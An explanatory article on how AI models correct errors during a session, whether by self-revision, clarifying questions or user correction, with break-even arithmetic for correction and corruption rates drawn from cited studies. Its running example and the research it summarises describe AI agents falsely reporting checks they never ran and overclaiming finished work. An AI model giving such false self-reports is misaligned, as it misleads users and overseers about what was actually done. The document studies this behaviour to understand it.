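# When an AI assistant should correct its own work and when it should ask the user

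## The three ways to correct an error during a session

When an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude makes a mistake, there are three ways to correct it before the conversation ends. The assistant can rewrite the work itself, ask the user a question, or deliver the work and let the user correct it. These methods fix different kinds of errors, and they differ in who has to put in the effort.

Suppose the owner of two shops, one in New York and one in Los Angeles, asks an assistant for a January sales report, gives it access to her payment records, and goes off to do something else. The draft has three problems. It lists sales of $41,200 for New York and $38,650 for Los Angeles but gives a total of $78,850, which is $1,000 too low. It counts days in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock, while the owner thinks of each shop's day as ending at midnight local time. It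 also says that the assistant matched the totals against the bank deposits, although the assistant never opened the deposit records.

The time zone changes the figures. A sale at six in the evening on 31 January in Los Angeles takes place at two in the morning on 1 February in UTC, so the draft leaves it out and instead includes sales from the late afternoon of 31 December. Either way of counting can be correct, and UTC is wrong in the draft only because this owner wanted something else. Square's developer guide *Time Handling* recommends UTC for totals across locations and local dates for reports that should match what staff see on their dashboard. *How report configuration works*, from Stripe, another payment company, describes a similar choice. Stripe's *Time zone customization* warns that transactions may seem duplicated or missing when two consecutive reports use different zones.

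A *session* runs from the owner's first request to the assistant's last reply, and the model stays the same throughout. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates feedback that redirects a single piece of work from feedback that developers use in training, which changes the model for everyone afterwards. Unless the product keeps notes between sessions, she will have to explain about local time again in February.

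When the assistant reviews its draft before sending it, its assessment is a *self-critique*. If it then rewrites the draft using only that assessment and no new information, that is *self-revision*. Adding up the column with a small program or opening the deposit records is an *outside check*, because it brings in evidence that the model did not produce by judgment alone. Researchers often group all of this under one name. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines "self-correction" as any refinement of a response by a language model during use, with or without tools, but sorts the methods by where the feedback comes from. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), also divides automated feedback into the model's own feedback and external feedback.

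A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks the owner before doing the work, such as "Should each day end at midnight local time or midnight UTC?" If it doesn't ask, she may read the draft, see that the Los Angeles figure disagrees with her dashboard, tell the assistant and receive a new version. Her message is *pushback*, and the whole exchange is one *correction round*. The assistant's *self-report* is whatever it tells her about what it did, what it checked and what failed, including the note about the bank deposits.

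### Errors of execution, intent and reporting

The wrong total is an error of *execution*. The model could calculate the right one from the two shop figures in the draft. The UTC day is an error of *intent*, since only the owner knows which kind of day she meant. The note is an error of *reporting* because it misinforms her about the work, however good the work is.

Others have drawn similar distinctions. OpenAI (2025), in its document on how its models should behave, separates misunderstanding a task, such as deleting every file when a user says "clean up my desktop", from understanding it but carrying it out badly, such as giving a wrong medication dose. It prescribes clarifying questions for misunderstandings. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines places in the logs of real programming sessions where a developer pushed back. It identifies seven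 forms of failure, including faulty implementation, misread intent and inaccurate self-reporting. In one case of misread intent, much like the time zone example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and the assistant built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls.

Whether an error is one of execution or intent depends on what the session contains. Tang and colleagues distinguish the instructions a developer states from the intentions a developer has. If the owner had written "use local time" and the assistant had used UTC anyway, the mistake would be one of execution, because the assistant had the information it needed. If December's report were in the same folder with "all times local" in its header, the assistant could have learned her preference without asking her. Some execution errors can't be fixed by self-review, however. If the draft applied an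 out-of-date sales tax rate because the model never learned the new one, the correct rate would be in a public document but not in the model. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model's feedback on its own work cannot identify information the model lacks, so this error calls for an outside check.

The owner probably didn't mention time zones because she doesn't think about them when she talks about a day. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaving things out is normal and mostly useful, since a request that specified everything would be as long as the work itself. Problems arise when people leave out details the assistant needs. The paper's example is a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and neither question is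 obviously better until it learns that the picture is for a furniture catalogue. An assistant may be able to draw any version of the scene, or count January in any time zone, and still not know which version the user wants.

Reporting errors are independent of the other two kinds. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that an assistant can report unfinished work accurately and can give a false account of work that is fine. Even if the shop totals matched the bank deposits to the cent, the note would still be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test, under which an assistant overclaims when its final reply asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that the evidence in its own context contradicts. Here, the list of files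 the assistant opened does not include the deposit records, which is enough to show overclaiming without deciding whether the model meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues also count a milder form, in which the records do not contradict a claim but do not fully support it, such as "Both shops checked" after a check of New York only.

### Which route reaches which error

| Error in the draft | The assistant revises | The assistant asks | The assistant delivers and the owner corrects |
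|---|---|---|---|
| Total $1,000 too low (execution) | Can reach it: both figures are in the draft | Little use: she knows no more than the assistant does | Works if she adds up the figures herself |
| Days counted in UTC (intent) | Cannot settle it without a clue in the files | Works with one question | Works if she sees that the figures disagree with her own |
| Deposit check that never happened (reporting) | Can reach it: the session's record shows which files the assistant opened | No use: she was not there | Works only if she asks for evidence or repeats the check |

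"Can reach" means only that the necessary information is within the assistant's grasp. Whether models in fact find such errors is a separate matter.

Self-critique helps somewhat with the time-zone error. An assistant that rereads its draft may notice that it chose UTC without being told to. It still can't tell which time zone is right, but it can ask, or it can print "days run from midnight to midnight UTC" at the top of the page. That note doesn't correct the error, but it gives the owner a fair chance of seeing the problem, which she would hardly have from the totals alone. Square recommends that anyone who builds such a report document the choice.

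The assistant can honestly repair the false note by deleting the sentence or by doing the check. Doing the check is better, because comparing the totals with the deposits might also reveal the missing $1,000. Leaving the note in especially weakens the third route. An owner who reads that somebody has already compared the totals with the bank has less reason to check them, so an error of reporting can keep an error of execution from being found. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, a coding assistant added some database code and told the user that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors as before. The assistant found only when challenged that its routine discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment. That user could see from the server errors that the fix had failed, but a monthly sales report gives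 no such sign when it is wrong.

### What each route costs

Self-revision uses more computation and makes the owner wait a little longer for a draft she has not yet seen. The other two routes take up her attention, which is usually scarcer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) lists three burdens a user may face: reading questions, writing answers, and receiving the wrong action. A correction round also requires the owner to find the error in the draft, whereas to answer a question about time zones she only needs to know what she wants.

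A question takes up the owner's time even when either answer would have led to the same report. If the assistant delivers the report first, she has no extra work when its guess was right, and when it was wrong, the assistant learns much the same thing from her correction as it would have from an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat acting as another way to learn what the user wants when the user can reply to a finished piece of work. This works poorly if the owner forwards the report to her accountant before she reads it closely.

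Self-revision takes none of her time, but repeated rewrites can spoil figures that were right, and they cannot reveal what she meant by a day. Questions fail when they are about the wrong thing, such as the colour of the charts, or when the user has no settled answer. Delivery fails when she does not notice the error, and it relies on users, who already do most of the correcting in practice. Outside checks can also mislead. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of assistants that work through a command line, points out that a passing check may mean either that the solution is correct or that the check missed an error. For example, a program that adds the two shop totals will catch the missing $1,000, but it will pass the corrected draft even though every day still ends at the wrong hour.

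### Where the ideas came from

Research on self-revision and research on asking the user began more than twenty years apart and addressed different problems. The critique-and-revise procedure comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic about making models less harmful without human labels for harm. The researchers gave a model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app for the job. When told to identify what was harmful in its reply, it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the idea. They could repeat the cycle, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution". This all happened during training,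 with no user waiting for a reply, and the final revisions became examples from which a model learned. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's training still has its model Claude critique and revise its own responses in this way.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) moved the loop from training into use. A single model, given a different prompt for each step, writes a draft, then feedback on it, then a new draft based on the request and all the earlier drafts and feedback. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. The prompts steer the model towards feedback that identifies the faulty passage and proposes a concrete change. For example, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model points out that this is slow and substitutes the formula N(N+1)/2.

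Madaan and colleagues introduce the method with the example of a person who drafts an email reading "Send me the data ASAP", then reconsiders and makes it more polite. That person knows the colleague and how urgent the data is, but a model rewriting the email for someone else may know neither. The sender may also have meant to be curt.

Interface designers worried about this kind of gap in the 1990s. Some wanted software agents that would act on a user's behalf, and others wanted better tools that left the user in control. In 1999, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two and set out twelve principles for doing so. Several could apply to the sales report. A system should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals and consider what the user is paying attention to before interrupting. It should use dialogue to settle the uncertainties that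 matter, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user. It should limit the harm from bad guesses and assume that users will often want to complete or refine what it produces.

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. When it could not determine the day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. LookOut could therefore already ask the user or deliver work for the user to correct, but it had no step for criticising its own output. It dealt only with uncertainty about what the user wanted, whereas Self-Refine looks only for problems in the draft.

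Recent work on clarifying questions builds on Horvitz's work. M R and colleagues cite his principles on uncertain goals and dialogue, and train a language model to ask questions accordingly. Neither Horvitz's tradition nor Self-Refine's began with errors in how an assistant reports its work, and neither had much reason to. LookOut produced an appointment form that the user could check at a glance, and Self-Refine produced text that the user could read in full. Reporting became a separate problem once people began to hand over long tasks and later read the assistant's account of what it had done.

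## When another round of self-revision raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Whether a round of self-revision raises accuracy depends on how much of the work was already correct, how often the revision fixes an error, and how often it makes correct work wrong.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, treats the matter as bookkeeping. Take a set of tasks and decide by a fixed rule whether each output is right or wrong. The rule might be a match with a known answer, or a program passing its tests. Then have the model revise every output and apply the same rule again. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of initially wrong outputs that the revision makes right. The *corruption rate*, γ (the Greek letter gamma), is the share of initially right outputs that it makes wrong. If p₀ is the share that was right before revision, then 1 − p₀ was wrong. Revision adds (1 − p₀)c to the share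 of right outputs and takes away p₀γ:

change in accuracy = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

If someone has marked both versions of each output in a set of tasks, the change in the number of correct outputs is exactly the number that revision corrected minus the number it made wrong. Outputs that were right both times or wrong both times don't change the total.

Suppose an assistant drafts 2,000 sales reports like the shop owner's, then revises them with a correction rate of 0.30 and a corruption rate of 0.05. If 1,200 of the drafts (60%) are right, revision fixes 240 of the 800 wrong ones and spoils 60 of the right ones, leaving 1,380 (69%) right. If 1,900 of the drafts (95%) are right, revision at the same rates fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 95 of the right ones, so accuracy falls to just under 92%. Revision lowers accuracy in the second case because there are fewer wrong drafts to fix and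 more right ones to spoil.

### The break-even point

Revision helps when (1 − p₀)c is greater than p₀γ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p₀ gives the condition

c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The fraction p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so for accuracy to rise, the correction rate must be more than 3 or 19 times the corruption rate, respectively. With a corruption rate of 5%, an assistant that starts at 75% accuracy has to fix more than 15% of its errors to improve, and one that starts at 95% has to fix more than 95%. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, even a perfect correction rate cannot make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

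Solving the same inequality for p₀ shows that revision helps only while accuracy is below c/(c + γ). With the rates in the example, this break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%.

Liu and Meng (2026) independently reached the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. They use it to decide whether a model should continue, with another revision made only if c/γ exceeds p₀/(1 − p₀). They tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general reasoning questions. Revision lowered accuracy only in models with a corruption rate above about 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

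The formula gives a boundary of about 0.5% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes a tenth of its errors, but the boundary changes with both numbers. A model that starts at 60% and fixes 30% of its errors can have a corruption rate of up to 20% before revision lowers its accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides real cases from a study of 29 models with downloadable weights. The cases come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The break-even column applies the formula to Zhang's counts.

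| Model and test | Right before revision | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

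The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors, and the larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Revision still lowered the larger model's accuracy and greatly raised the smaller one's, because the larger model started above its break-even point, the initial accuracy at which revision fixes as many answers as it spoils. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 pairings of a model with a test.

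### GPT-4's totals on 200 problems

Early reports of self-revision on reasoning problems were more hopeful. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains in two of them to the answer key. The experimenters had compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the revision as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues repeated the test without the key, having GPT-4 review its answer, write feedback and answer again. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round and 178 after two.

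GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result still shows the limits of such totals. They give only the number of corruptions minus corrections, which was eight in the first round. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so Reitich calculates that GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine of them and corrupted between eight and 17 right answers. That puts the corruption rate between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

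A round of self-revision can change many answers while barely changing the total number correct. Zhang compared the answers that Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, gave to 1,319 problems before and after revision. The model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct answers wrong, so its total fell by only four, from 1,220 to 1,216.

GPT-4's second round narrows the range, provided that both rates were the same in both rounds. The two losses then give two equations:

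9c − 191γ = −8

17c − 183γ = −5

Solving for the two rates gives a correction rate of about 32% and a corruption rate of about 5.7%, close to the rates in the sales-report example. The estimate of the corruption rate is fairly reliable, but the estimate of the correction rate is not. One more right answer after the second round would have raised the estimated correction rate to 44%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 20%.

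With the answer key, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195 by correcting four of its nine wrong ones. Its score couldn't fall, because only wrong answers were sent back for revision, which made the corruption rate zero by design. The correction rate doesn't carry over to a model working without the key, which has to decide for itself which answers to change. Huang and colleagues also note that anyone who already has the answers has little reason to ask the model.

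"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concludes that the models it tested could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When a revision changed whether an answer was correct, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

Starting accuracy also depends on how well the first prompt is written. Huang and colleagues reran one of Self-Refine's tests, a writing task with required content. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Some of the apparent gain from self-correction can therefore come from instructions that were missing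 from the first prompt.

### Repeated rounds

If an assistant keeps revising, each output can move back and forth between right and wrong. The simplest model of this assumes that c and γ are the same in every round, and that the chance of a change depends only on whether the current version is right. Mathematicians call such a process a two-state Markov chain. The outputs that are right after a round are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

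p₁ = (1 − γ)p₀ + c(1 − p₀)

Each round changes accuracy by the same rule, so accuracy settles where gains equal losses, at (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives c/(c + γ), the break-even accuracy again. In the example this is 85.7%, and at that level about 4.3% of all reports go from wrong to right in each round while the same share go from right to wrong. Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by 1 − c − γ, which is 0.65 in the example.

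| Rounds of revision | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same curve. They use the share of right answers that the model keeps, which is 1 − γ, and call the correction rate a "critique score". Their limit is written differently but equals c/(c + γ). They measured the rates in one round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predictions fitted closely across eight models and eight sets of questions, though they did not test every model on every set. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to different values between 0 and 100%, and it reached the same final accuracy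 each time.

The limit that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B with "Are you sure?", it gave up so many right answers that the limit fell below its starting accuracy, and further rounds lowered its accuracy towards that limit. Liu and Meng, who use the same two-state model, found a prompt that reduced the corruption rate, which is the share of right answers that a round of revision makes wrong. GPT-4o-mini had been losing 6.2 points at a corruption rate of 2%. When the prompt made it verify its answer first, the rate fell to zero and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The small gain also shows that GPT-4o-mini still corrected few of its errors with the new prompt.

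If the rates c and γ are constant and add up to less than 1, each round of revision moves accuracy closer to its limit, in the same direction as the first round but by less each time. A rise in accuracy followed by a fall is therefore evidence that the rates have changed.

### When the remaining errors are the harder ones

In some experiments, accuracy rises with the first revisions and then falls. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, had six models answer questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions, and revise their answers up to five times. When the models wrote free-text answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two and then often levelled off or declined. Early changes often corrected mistakes, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which tests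 a method of redirecting a model's reasoning partway through, the first round also brought most of the improvement. When each new answer replaced the old one, Qwen3-8B peaked at the second round and slipped slightly at the third, while the smaller Qwen3-4B was still improving at the third.

A difference in set-up may explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. They gave the model only its latest answer in each round, so nothing from earlier rounds could influence it. Llama 3 8B was also the only model for which they directly checked that the rates held steady. Rahmani and colleagues kept all the earlier attempts in the conversation, as does Self-Refine. The same is true of an ordinary chat in which the assistant's previous drafts remain.

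Even if a model treats every draft the same way in every round, the correction rate for the whole set can fall because the easy errors tend to be fixed first. Suppose half of the 800 wrong sales reports contain addition slips, which the assistant fixes 55% of the time, and half use the wrong time zone, which it fixes 5% of the time. The first round corrects 30% of the reports overall, as before, and leaves 180 addition slips and 380 time-zone errors. The correction rate for these is only 21%. If the corruption rate stays at 5%, the break-even accuracy falls from about 86% to 81%, so a forecast based on the first round alone would be too optimistic.

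*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that more accurate models fix a smaller share of their own errors. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to correct the ones it had got wrong. DeepSeek's chat model, which was right 94% of the time, fixed 16.7% of its errors in a single attempt. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku 29.1%, though both had started at about 70% accuracy or less. Li's explanation is that a stronger model's few remaining errors are harder to fix because they are in how it set up the problem rather than in the arithmetic.

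Li's three-round results allow a rough test of whether each model fixes a constant share of its remaining errors per round. At a constant 16.7%, DeepSeek would have fixed 42% of its errors by the third round, but it stalled at 20% after the first. The same calculation predicts 61% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for Claude 3 Haiku, fairly close to the 68% and 61% that Li observed. A constant rate therefore fits the two weaker models tolerably and the strong one badly. However, DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the margin of error on its single-attempt rate runs from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Li also used a different procedure for the three-round test, and the models themselves classified their errors as deep or shallow. The explanation is therefore plausible but not established by these results.

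Right answers can also become more vulnerable in later rounds. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models check their own solutions, find the first faulty step and start again from there. An answer left the loop as soon as the model judged it correct. Over successive rounds, the models caught more of the wrong answers still in the loop but recognised fewer of the right ones. Sorting probably explains some of this again, since a right answer still in the loop after several rounds is often one the model has already misjudged.

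Over the whole procedure, the models fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks, which is true of the rates. At these rates, the procedure fixes a larger number of answers than it breaks, and so raises accuracy, only when fewer than about 73% are right at the start.

The two-state model also ignores how an answer came to be right or wrong. Reitich tested this with a two-step chain in which Mistral solved a problem again after reading Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich multiplied the rates for the separate steps and compared the product with the rates observed across the whole chain. Within each sample of 600 problems, the average gap was between two and six percentage points, but for one group of problems it reached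 13. The two-state model is therefore good enough for a rough forecast but can be well off for a particular kind of problem.

### When to stop

An assistant should revise again only while the chance that its current version is right is below c/(c + γ), where c is the chance that the coming round corrects a wrong answer and γ is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. These rates often get worse in later rounds, so a gain in round one doesn't by itself justify round two.

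The rule so far treats spoiling a right answer and leaving a wrong one unfixed as equally bad. Zhang's version adds a weight for the harm of a corruption and a penalty for the extra computation. If breaking a correct sales report does twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the break-even accuracy in the example drops from 86% to 75%, even before counting the computation. Zhang's experiments test only the case with equal weights and no penalty for computation. The user's attention also matters, more so when the alternative is to ask her.

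An assistant cannot determine these quantities from its own drafts, because it does not know which of them are right. Someone has to measure them beforehand on tasks with known answers, grading each output before and after revision. Accurate assistants need the largest samples. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, only ten of 200 outputs are wrong, far too few to estimate a correction rate. At a corruption rate of 0.5%, revision would make about one of the other 190 answers wrong, or none.

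The measurements also have to be made under the same conditions as the work itself. In one of Reitich's tests, Mistral solved arithmetic problems while it could see Llama 3.2's solutions. Rates from two samples predicted the accuracy on a third, with the same mix of difficulty, to within about 0.8 points on average. When Reitich made all the problems equally difficult, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced it to 3.8. Changing what the model sees can matter just as much. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when it also saw material Mistral had produced for the same tasks.

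A developer can use these averages to decide whether to switch on self-revision for a type of task, but choosing which drafts to revise takes a further signal, such as the model's confidence in each one. Zhang tried classifiers that predict from the first answer alone whether revising it will help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively produced none of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on questions it had not seen before.

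An assistant can also write the revision first and then decide whether to keep it. This saves no computation but may prevent some harmful changes. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, such a rule did better after one round than always taking the new answer, and further rounds then added nothing. But a model also makes the decision to keep or replace, and irrelevant details can sway it. When Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers to each of 200 problems, it picked the original answer 79% of the time when that answer was listed first, but only 28% of the time when the list was shuffled.

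## Which tasks models can repair by rereading their own answers

A model's correction and corruption rates can vary greatly by type of task. When Zhang had models revise every answer, accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K's school mathematics. One likely reason is that a model can redo a sum and compare the results, whereas rereading a short text mostly leads it to make another judgment.

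In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which a second pass works. They chose tasks where a model might be able to check its answer, recheck a long chain of reasoning or weigh alternatives, so their results show what self-revision can do under favourable conditions.

### Five models on six benchmarks

The five models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. When Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on three of the benchmarks.

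In SAT (satisfiability) problems, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) has 23 kinds of puzzle, which the researchers split into multiple-choice and open-answer questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice ones without images. The other three benchmarks are the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

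For SAT and the word games, the model answered, then saw the task and its answer again and decided whether to revise the answer. For BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a critique in a separate step before revising. The critique prompt included instructions to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to write "No errors found" if the reasoning was sound. The models had no tools, answer key or human feedback.

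Stav and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a change in accuracy was more than chance. The test compares the number of answers that revision corrected with the number it corrupted, leaving out those that stayed right or stayed wrong. The games have graded scores, so for those they used paired t-tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to compare scores with and without revision.

Revision raised the score in 31 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs, counting the two parts of BBEH as separate benchmarks, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. When the results of the five models were pooled, the gain was significant on every benchmark.

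### Repairs on logic problems

The gains were largest on SAT. One example is the formula (A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C). Finding values that satisfy all three parts takes some trial and error, and can require a lot when there are many variables. Checking a proposed answer only requires looking at each part once. If a draft sets all three letters to true, the first two parts hold and the third fails. The check also shows where to look for a repair, since setting C to false fixes the third part and keeps the other two true.

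On SAT, self-revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. The share ranged from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved 97% of the formulas on its first attempt. No model changed more than 2.1% of all SAT items from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE.

Counting spoiled answers as a share of all items understates how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, especially when few of its first answers were right. The table converts the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 into correction and corruption rates.

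| Benchmark | Right before revision | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| BBEH, open answer | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | +3.2 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

On SAT, Haiku corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and changed none of its 177 right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it corrected 51 of 260 wrong answers but changed 53 of 140 right answers to wrong ones, leaving it with two fewer right answers than before.

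Haiku gained accuracy on HLE even though it abandoned 17 of its 22 right answers, because it also switched to the right choice on 22 of the 178 questions it had got wrong. A model can make a gain like this without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) provides a baseline for such cases. A model that replaces a wrong answer with one of the three remaining choices at random will be right a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that when the researchers told it that an answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reached 41%, and two weaker models reached only 17%.

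Some of the improvement on SAT may come from the instructions in the second prompt. The task in the first prompt was to find values that satisfy every clause, but only the second prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have prevented some of the same errors, much as a fuller first prompt did in the writing task that Huang and colleagues reran.

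### How far verifiability explains the gains

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of BBEH's 23 kinds of puzzle from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. Kinds rated higher on either measure tended to gain more from revision, averaged across the five models. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning intensity, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

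Revision lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on the five kinds of puzzle rated below 40 for both verifiability and reasoning, and raised it by an average of 6.1 points on the other 18. Movie recommendation, rated 8 for verifiability and 12 for reasoning, lost 4.3 points. Word sorting, rated 74 for verifiability, gained 7.9 points.

The two ratings were largely unrelated. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, scored 97 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability. They gained 16.2 points, the most of any task. Stav and colleagues suggest that a second pass helps on such puzzles by taking the model back through its reasoning. It may also help by giving the model another attempt, whether or not it notices an error in the first.

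These correlations are only suggestive. They rest on two models' ratings, and averaging the gains over several models tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is for any one of them. The correlation with verifiability was 0.68 for Haiku alone but 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. One exception to the pattern was a bracket-matching task, which had the highest verifiability rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points.

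When revising its own work, a model can verify an answer only with what it already has. It can therefore check the total in the shop owner's report but not the time zone.

### The same method on different tasks

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which applies the same correction methods to seven sets of questions and averages the results over several models. One method, RCI, has the model criticise its answer and then revise it. It raised accuracy by 5.9 points on AQUA, a set of mathematics questions, and lowered it by 5.3 points on HumanEval, which asks for short programs. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes itself specific questions about its draft, raised accuracy by 18.9 points on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and lowered it by 1.4 points on questions about everyday knowledge.

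A test soon shows whether a program works, but a model that only rereads the program can't run it and has to predict what it would do. This is much harder than checking one clause of a formula. The form of the critique also matters. Chain-of-Verification raised the HumanEval score by 4.3 points, whereas RCI lowered it.

A method can also help on one task and not another because the starting accuracy differs. Tie and colleagues found that Chain-of-Verification, used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected 32% of wrong answers on GPQA and made 8% of right ones wrong. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, the figures were 52% and 7%. Both rates are better on HotpotQA, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting accuracy was 88% there and only 32% on GPQA. If these rates hold for its own first answers, the method would raise its accuracy by about 19 points on GPQA and by almost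 nothing on HotpotQA.

CorrectBench used only about 100 questions from each set and ran no significance tests, so differences of a few points could be noise. The large gains on GPQA also call for caution because some of the first answers may have failed for reasons other than bad reasoning. The average score before revision was 18.6%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four choices.

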